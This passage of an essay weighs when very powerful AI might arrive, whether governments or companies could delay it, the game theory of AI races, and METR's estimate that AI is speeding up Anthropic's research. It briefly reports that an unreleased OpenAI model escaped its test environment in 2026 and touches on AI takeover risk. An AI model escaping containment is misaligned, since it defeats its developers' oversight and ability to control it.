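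Other sceptics think language models succeeded partly through luck. Their developers used graphics chips that manufacturers had improved for video games, a network design that researchers had built for translation, and text that people had put on the internet for other reasons. A different approach might need chips, designs or data that don't exist yet, so the speed of the past decade may be a poor guide to the next. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, has gone further, claiming that OpenAI set that progress back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

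If Chollet is right, the failure of language models could bring AGI closer by freeing people and money for better ideas. Several other network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which is some evidence that luck isn't important. But they may perform similarly because they all share the same limitation.

### What a missing idea does to the date

Suppose that very powerful AI needs one new idea, that the chance of finding it is 5% each year, and that the AI follows soon afterwards. The chance of still waiting after $n$ years is $0.95^n$, which falls to one half when

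$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95} \approx 13.5$$

So the median wait is about 14 years. But there is a 23% chance that the idea comes within five years, and a 21% chance that it takes more than 30. Nobody knows the true annual chance, and other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance within 5 years | Median wait | Chance of more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, 10% a year | 41% | 7 years | 4% |
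| One idea, 5% a year | 23% | 14 years | 21% |
| One idea, 2% a year | 10% | 35 years | 55% |
| One idea, equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year | 23% | 18 years | 39% |
| Two ideas, one after the other, 5% a year each | 2% | 34 years | 55% |

Being unsure how hard the problem is makes a very long wait more likely. Suppose one person thinks AI's chance of arriving each year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, and another is sure it is 5%. Both should see about the same chance of AI arriving within five years, but the first should see nearly twice the chance of waiting more than 30. Needing a second new idea would raise the chance of a long wait even more. TsviBT expects AGI to require a series of discoveries, and in 2023 he gave it only a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075.

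The "distraction" reply assumes that most people now alive will live to see very powerful AI, but they may not if it requires a new idea. A 30-year-old might expect to live about another 45 years. If the idea has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 90% chance it arrives in that time, but at 1% a year the chance is only 36%.

Being certain that the idea will come is not enough reason to treat its date as secondary. If it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it is about as likely to arrive within five years as to take more than 30, and preparations for one case may be useless in the other. TsviBT wants people to work on projects that would be useful if AGI takes 20 or 50 years, as well as on urgent ones. He says almost nobody is interested when he proposes the long-term ones, because they expect AGI within a decade.

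## Could people decide not to build it?

Even if very powerful AI is technically possible, it will arrive only if people keep paying for it, working on it and allowing it. Premise 2 of the "distraction" reply is that nobody will prevent it. People who call its arrival inevitable may mean any of these:

1. Nobody can prevent it for ever.
2. Nobody can delay it by years.
3. No single company or country can stop it alone.

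These claims need different evidence. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would carry on, but we can't infer from that what would happen if a law closed both, or if the United States and China agreed to stop together. A ban could also last thirty years without being permanent.

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) objects that the word "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that much time. He suggests attaching a number of years, so that something is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within ten. Without a time limit, people can go from "machines will surpass us eventually" to "so we should build them now", which Borretti compares to reasoning that you will die one day, so why not today.

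The "distraction" reply depends most on the claim about how many years governments could postpone very powerful AI. If they can postpone it by a decade or two, they partly decide when it arrives, and forecasting that date is a little like forecasting when a country will hold a referendum.

### Why it might be impossible to stop

People who doubt that society could decide not to build very powerful AI usually point to competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They wanted society to have the option of taking more time, but wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company that stops for a year may lose its customers, and its researchers can take jobs with a rival. Governments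 also have military reasons to keep going. According to comments published with the statement, AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

Falling costs are another reason. If training a dangerous model cost $10 billion today and the price halved every year, it would cost about $10 million after ten years, which thousands of organisations could afford. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. He expects that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He thinks that if every powerful group held back at once, that would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

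The best-known general statement of the idea is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence*. It holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture assumes that these efforts continue, so it can't be used to show that they will. It also gives no date, and would still be true if very powerful AI arrived in 2400. Bostrom also describes a stronger argument, that blocking research is futile because somebody somewhere will do it anyway. He presents it as what scientists say when a policymaker threatens their funding, and Grace reads him as rejecting it.

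Competition and falling costs are good reasons to doubt that one company can stop AI. They also make a permanent ban hard to imagine, since it would have to hold in every country while powerful AI got cheaper to build. But neither rules out a delay of ten or twenty years.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or left alone because of worries about safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s, then met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. Very few people have tried to clone humans or edit the genes of embryos. Countries reached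 similar positions without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who produced gene-edited babies there.

A technology's value doesn't guarantee that people will hurry to develop it, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

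Most of these examples are delays, some of which have ended. They are strong evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology for years, but much weaker evidence that they can do so forever. Grace herself writes that people probably won't avoid AGI forever. She suspects that her opponents treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. One extra year would give eight billion people more time to do something useful about the problem, and politics and public opinion can change a great deal in a year.

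AI may still be harder to restrain than most of the things on her list. A vaccine doesn't give its first owner a military advantage. A ban on gene-edited babies can survive one violation, because a court punishes the scientist and the rest of the world carries on as before. But if one secret project could produce an AI capable of taking over, a single violation might be enough to defeat the purpose of a ban.

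Borretti has two replies to people who think the economic rewards of AI are too large for anyone to refuse. First, he expects superintelligent machines to take control of the economy they create, so people would not get the rewards. This will persuade only readers who share his pessimism. Second, he points out that rich countries routinely block profitable activities, including building ordinary houses. He exaggerates when he calls nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, but he is right that opponents have kept the industry far smaller than it could have been.

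### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Both sides can find evidence in the history of nuclear weapons. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. Leo Szilard and other physicists had tried to keep their results from Germany by asking journals to record papers but delay printing them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Even North Korea, which is poor and isolated, eventually built one. Anyone who looks only at these events will probably conclude that a powerful enough weapon is bound to be built and then to spread.

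Yet nuclear weapons spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all took an interest in them and then gave up the idea. No country has used one in war since 1945.

Borretti thinks the case for inevitability was stronger for the bomb than for AI. By his count there are effectively two leading AI companies, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The same few researchers move between companies and adopt the same methods at about the same time. Only the United States and China are in the race. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. His count leaves out Google, but adding a third American company doesn't change the argument much.

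Borretti's argument depends on AI staying expensive, as he acknowledges when he rules out the possibility that a lone genius could run a superintelligence on a laptop. Byrnes fears something close to that, since he thinks an AI that learns as the brain does might need only one gaming graphics card. If Byrnes is right, AI development is centralised only because nobody has yet worked out how to build such an AI.

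The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. The countries that gave up the bomb did so after others had built it, so their restraint shows that people can limit a weapon's spread and use. Nobody prevented its invention, and with very powerful AI the invention matters most. Inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants. They could look for giant data centres too, but a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Giving up bombs also costs less, because they don't earn their makers billions of dollars a year from ordinary customers. On the other hand, governments can control their bombs, and a government that expected to lose control of an AI would have much less reason to want one.

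### Racing because the other side will race

Grace uses simple games to show why that last difference matters. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs each player 1 unit, and a player who builds while the other doesn't takes all 10 of the other's units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build, and both end up 1 unit poorer than if neither had.

Now suppose that building is dangerous. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no disaster, the players are back in the ordinary arms race. The average results, with player A's first, are:

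| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A does not build** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither player wants to be the only builder, because −1 is worse than 0. But a player who expects the other to build should build too, because −6 is better than −10. The players can therefore settle into either outcome, and which one they get depends on what they expect. If A thinks that B will build with probability $q$, then building gives A an average of $-1-5q$, while holding back gives $-10q$. Building is better when

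$$-1-5q > -10q, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.2$$

So if each player sees even a one-in-four chance that the other will build, both will build and both will lose 6 units on average, although they could have lost nothing. If someone convinced them both that the technology was inevitable, they would both build it and make the belief true. The same calculation gives a reason for hope, because a player who is at least 80% sure that the other will hold back has no reason to build.

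The outcome also depends on how dangerous building is. With the same stakes, a player should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Grace made up the numbers to show how the game works, and warns that the real stakes are different. Human extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed about 8%. But the larger loss wouldn't deter a player who was sure the other would build, because in this game one builder is as dangerous as two.

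Real players may also disagree about the danger. If B thinks the chance of disaster is only 10%, B will build anyway, and A should then follow even if A thinks the chance is 50%. Good evidence of danger might then achieve as much as a treaty. Grace compares the extreme case to eating sand, which everyone avoids without any agreement because they know it's a bad idea. Borretti similarly argues that China's leaders have as much reason as anyone not to destroy themselves.

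In a more detailed model, Grace lets the players divide their effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. In one version, the player does best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. This holds even though the conditions seem to favor racing, since unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. With other plausible numbers, the player does better by racing, so the model is mainly evidence that the answer isn't obvious.

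AI companies are already playing something like this game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic can do more to move rivals towards safer practices if it leads the field, but admits that leading also speeds the field up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that rivals follow Anthropic's example, but objects that this spreads the race to superintelligence along with the good practices.

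### Who benefits if people believe it?

O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in Noema magazine describes how a belief in inevitability affects investment and careers. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where the future seems to be happening, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose funding and staff. O'Sullivan argues that the prediction ends up looking accurate because it "commanded resources".

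He thinks the companies gain most from this story, because it justifies enormous valuations and makes ordinary regulation seem trivial beside the end of the world. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman returned within days. The episode shows how little control directors may have over their own company, although the board wasn't trying to stop AI.

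The companies' motives don't show whether they're right, since a convenient belief can still be true. O'Sullivan also complains that the promised date keeps moving later, but most forecasts have moved earlier since 2020. His argument that the prediction attracts money and talent is more persuasive, and it doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest.

The events of 2026 fit his view of the companies only in part. Altman and Amodei both asked governments to slow their companies down, which they would hardly have done if inevitability were just a sales pitch. But asking for regulation in general is easier than accepting a strict law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill and thought it might even make keeping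 a dangerous model off the market legally harder.

### What happened when companies slowed down

Two leading companies held back their own training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and protected it better against theft. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

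Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic continued its research. Its staff and their AI agents could spend the six weeks finding better methods with the models they already had, then use those methods in January. The model has been wrong about the pace of progress before, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates this delay, but even a delay several times longer would be less than two weeks.

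Amodei also announced an experiment that affects research more directly. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it to improve the abilities of later models. He suggests that the law should require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Two groups estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Waiting period | Lifland: delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Lifland: delay to very powerful AI | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
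|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, so the gains are far smaller than Amodei hoped for. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared that first essay to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*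 (2026).

These estimates strongly support the claim that no company can stop AI alone, but they don't show that a delay of years is impossible, because they measure small restrictions that leave most of the research running. Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Since Amodei puts Chinese models only 6 to 12 months behind American ones, the United States could not take that long without an agreement with China or some way of slowing China down. Lifland wants to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

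Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns whether a pause is feasible, while the other two are reasons not to want one.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, until people understand AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other measures. A developer could cheat, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Pachocki notes that the limit would miss progress outside pre-training, which by Ivanov's estimate accounts for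 about half of recent gains.

### What governments could do

Limits that apply to every company remove much of the pressure to race, and by December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for them, none of which had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI joined Amodei in calling for guardrails, so both companies at least say they want some kind of limits.

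These bills make it hard to argue that governments can't slow AI down, but the bills may come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then, in 2027. Whether anyone can prevent very powerful AI therefore depends partly on when it would otherwise arrive. If that were 2040, governments would have time to write the law, hire the inspectors and negotiate with China.

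The United States already restricts advanced chips, which AI developers need. Chinese companies had been getting round the rules by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for such chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support three bills on chip controls.

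In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's biggest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing power of the world's biggest, in Tennessee. According to the 2020 scaling law, a training run with 7% as much computing power ends with a loss about 14% higher. That is a large difference, since GPT-4's loss was only about 20% higher than that of OpenAI's best model of 2026. Chinese models are closer behind than this suggests, perhaps because one data centre is not a whole country's supply and because methods can spread without the chips.

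Chip controls could make a slowdown easier or harder. They could give American companies a longer lead, and so more time to be careful. But if Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to win, they may become more certain that the United States will race, which in Grace's game is a reason for China to race too. Grace also points out that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

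Nobody knows how long such a slowdown would last. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) opposes a pause because it might never end. It argues that AI's recent progress depends on a surge of investment, that investors frighten easily, and that after a pause only the slow improvement of chips would be left to drive progress. This is a guess about markets, but it comes from someone who badly wants superintelligence and doesn't think it is coming anyway.

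## Is progress speeding up, and does speed matter apart from the date?

Anthropic announced its training delay in November 2026, the same month METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If that speed lasts, very powerful AI will arrive sooner. Speed would matter even if the date stayed the same, because people would have to cope with more change in each remaining year.

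### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR's staff saw data that AI companies normally keep secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

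The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other companies may do more than Anthropic to tune their models for tests, which would make the comparison between companies less reliable.

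Unreleased models also affect estimates of the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the release of Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The latest internal models make that interpretation hard to defend, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

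METR is less sure about the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power. They think factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but they guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it might not settle the question.

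Anthropic had been more cautious about its own speed-up in a public report in August, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling.

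AI progress had already sped up once. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's doubling is largely in addition to that earlier speedup. But the earlier speedup also shows that a new training method can accelerate progress without AI doing the research.

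### Why doubling progress might take a tenfold speed-up

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI systems improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more ability out of the same computing power. AI research assistants speed up only the methods. Let $s$ be the share of the old progress that came from better methods. If computing power keeps growing as before, then doubling total progress requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

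$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

That is 3 if methods accounted for half of the old progress, and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step is to work out how much more labour that would take. Researchers need time to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives them equal weight:

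$$R \propto L^{0.5} K^{0.5}$$

Here $R$ is the rate at which methods improve, $L$ is research labour and $K$ is the computing power available for experiments. If $K$ gets no extra boost, $R$ grows with the square root of $L$, so tripling $R$ takes nine times as much labour. The range of 2 to 3 for $R$ therefore becomes 4 to 9 for $L$.

Finally, easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic used to make up for this by hiring, but its human workforce can't suddenly grow much faster. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks that after several months the speed-up in labour might have to be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

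Cotra's tenfold speed-up in labour means that staff get through ten days of work in a day. That differs from having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says AI provides a fourfold speed-up if Anthropic would be just as happy to lose AI altogether and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

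The squaring in the second step magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table assumes that half of the earlier progress came from methods and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It also leaves out Cotra's third step.

| Speed-up in total progress | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
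| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli questions a different assumption, that computing power for experiments got no extra boost. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about computing power for training doesn't settle whether experiments got such a boost, because they are a separate use of chips.

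By Cotra's formula, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times the labour if computing power for experiments stays on its old path, but only three times the labour if that computing power is also three times higher than it would have been. Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is also uncertain. If he is right, a law that limited computing power for research would slow AI more than one might expect from METR's 80%.

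### Other evidence on how much AI helps researchers

Kwa estimated the speed-up in labour differently, starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026 they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this figure and warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a speed-up of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

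Kwa (2026) settled on about 2.5 but noted that others at METR disagreed. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. People also use it to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

If the true speed-up rose from 2.5 in the spring to 10 in the autumn, it quadrupled in about half a year. That is possible, since Anthropic had better models by the autumn and Cotra's figure covers all of a researcher's work. But it is at least as likely that one of the estimates is badly wrong.

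Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold. People are poor judges of this. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa recalls, AI made programmers about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Those programmers had little experience with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. A survey report that METR (2026) published the same month explains that people may overstate the benefit even if they time themselves correctly, because they do extra tasks that AI makes quick, including some that weren't worth doing before.

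OpenAI has more direct data on its own agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, twice the share in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers were using $23,000 worth of AI a day, but OpenAI said that people were still central to the work.

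Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks, and a failure at one task doesn't affect the others. The agent will complete all five unaided only 2% of the time, because $0.46^5 \approx 0.02$. At 79% per task, the figure is 31%. A researcher who uses the agent, checks each step and repairs the failures can still save a great deal of time, but the project can't go ahead without that researcher.

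Researchers could also become unable to track the acceleration as it happens. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion": a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on, until machines left human intelligence far behind. METR's finding doesn't show that this has begun, because AI could double the pace of research and the pace could then stay at that level for years.

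An explosion requires AI to get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and that each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings, in months, is

$$12\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1})$$

| Each doubling takes | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
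| 20% less time ($r = 0.8$) | 22 months | 40 months | 54 months |
| the same time ($r = 1$) | 24 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 20% more time ($r = 1.2$) | 26 months | 89 months | 312 months |

When $r$ is 0.8, the formula allows any number of doublings within five years, though in practice something such as electricity would run out first. When $r$ is 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. But after two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than five months apart. So one fast year at one company can't show whether there will be an explosion.

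In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that an explosion was not imminent. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of the research process. He expected each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the one before, and each further step to need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment, published five weeks later, is good evidence against that last point, at least for Anthropic, but much weaker evidence against the others.

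The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated. According to Smith's summary of their work, each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. Progress can still accelerate if spending rises faster than the cost per unit. They also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

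Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will improve at AI research the way it has at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel says the models succeeded by being extraordinarily persistent and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that AI research has plenty of easy discoveries to be made by working that way. He also says computers can check the results of AI research, as they can in mathematics, where this let models practise so effectively.

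Mathematics shows how quickly AI can go from poor to superhuman, but AI research is slower and more expensive to check. A computer can verify a proof in minutes. A new training method may work on a small network and fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel says today's AI works at about ten times human speed, but it still has to wait for experiments to finish. A task can also be checkable and still be hard for AI. A computer can test whether code runs a model correctly, but in OpenAI's results, agents failed at three quarters of those tasks.

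In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that models' weakness at basic learning makes them less productive. He thinks it is naive to expect a model like GPT-6 to automate all office work. But his claim is about AI research in particular, and he gives it until 2030 to come true.

Narayanan sees more gaps between AI that does tasks and AI that takes off. People can hand a task to AI without fully automating it, and a company can automate every task without automating the whole process. Even then, the company may produce more work without making faster progress. Narayanan's main example is programming, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They deliver software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users benefit.

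He also worries about a pattern in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make that worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. He admits it is probably too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

Narayanan wrote this in response to a chart from Anthropic that rated how far AI had automated its research. The highest level of automation was still at 0%. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that its AI, Claude, would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Narayanan thinks people will still do the work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over to AI, and that this work will limit the pace no matter how much else AI does.

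The next year or two should help decide between these views. If progress speeds up again in 2027 while spending on researchers and computing power grows no faster than before, Garicano and Imas would have trouble explaining the extra progress. If it speeds up only in step with spending, or settles at the new pace, Patel's comparison with mathematics would look weaker.

The kind of work that AI does matters as much as the amount. An agent that could choose a research direction, run experiments over several months and recognise a dead end would be much stronger evidence of an approaching explosion than one that did two-hour tasks perfectly. Outsiders may have trouble finding out what kind of work AI is doing, though. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

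### Dangers that don't require an explosion

Almost every discussion of AI safety that Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He suggests this may be the wrong way to think about safety.

He has a point, because AI can become dangerous without an explosion. An unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's test environment in August 2026, when the company's agents still couldn't complete half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. AI agents can also already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. An AI that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same harm even if it improved slowly. Someone who feared only an explosion might be persuaded by Naam and relax too soon.

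The same reasoning applies to control. If researchers can't make a superintelligent AI do what people want, it will be dangerous whether it took two years to build or twenty. But twenty years would give them more time to learn how.

The speed of progress still matters, but asking whether there will be an explosion is a crude way to ask about it. AI abilities could double every year, every seven months or every four months without an explosion, and each rate would give hospitals a different amount of time to see attacks on others and fix their own computers.

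### How quickly do effects follow abilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than the speed of adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each happens at its own pace. Methods can improve in months, but organisations have to change their habits, rules and staffing before they benefit much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

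One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A better model might have helped, but finding out how the tool worked on real wards still took time. Organisations doing dangerous work have good reason to go slowly.

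Their account also explains why years of rapid progress in AI had done so little to employment and economic growth by late 2026. But an AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. It can automate its own work first and leave difficult customers until the models are better. In that case, slow diffusion elsewhere would be very weak evidence of how fast AI was improving inside the company.

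Physical work also limits how much AI can speed up progress. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of laboratory research followed by six years of trials in patients. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the drug would still take 6.4 years, and even instantaneous research would only cut that to six. The same limit applies to building factories, power stations and the plants that make AI's own chips. Robots could eventually build these faster, but AI still has trouble with simple physical tasks, such as making coffee in a real kitchen.

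These delays are a good reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive gradually, but less reason to expect the same of its dangers. A criminal can use AI to break into computers without a regulator's approval or retrained staff, while the organisations defending themselves often need both. If AI improves quickly and these organisations adopt it slowly, they fall further behind.

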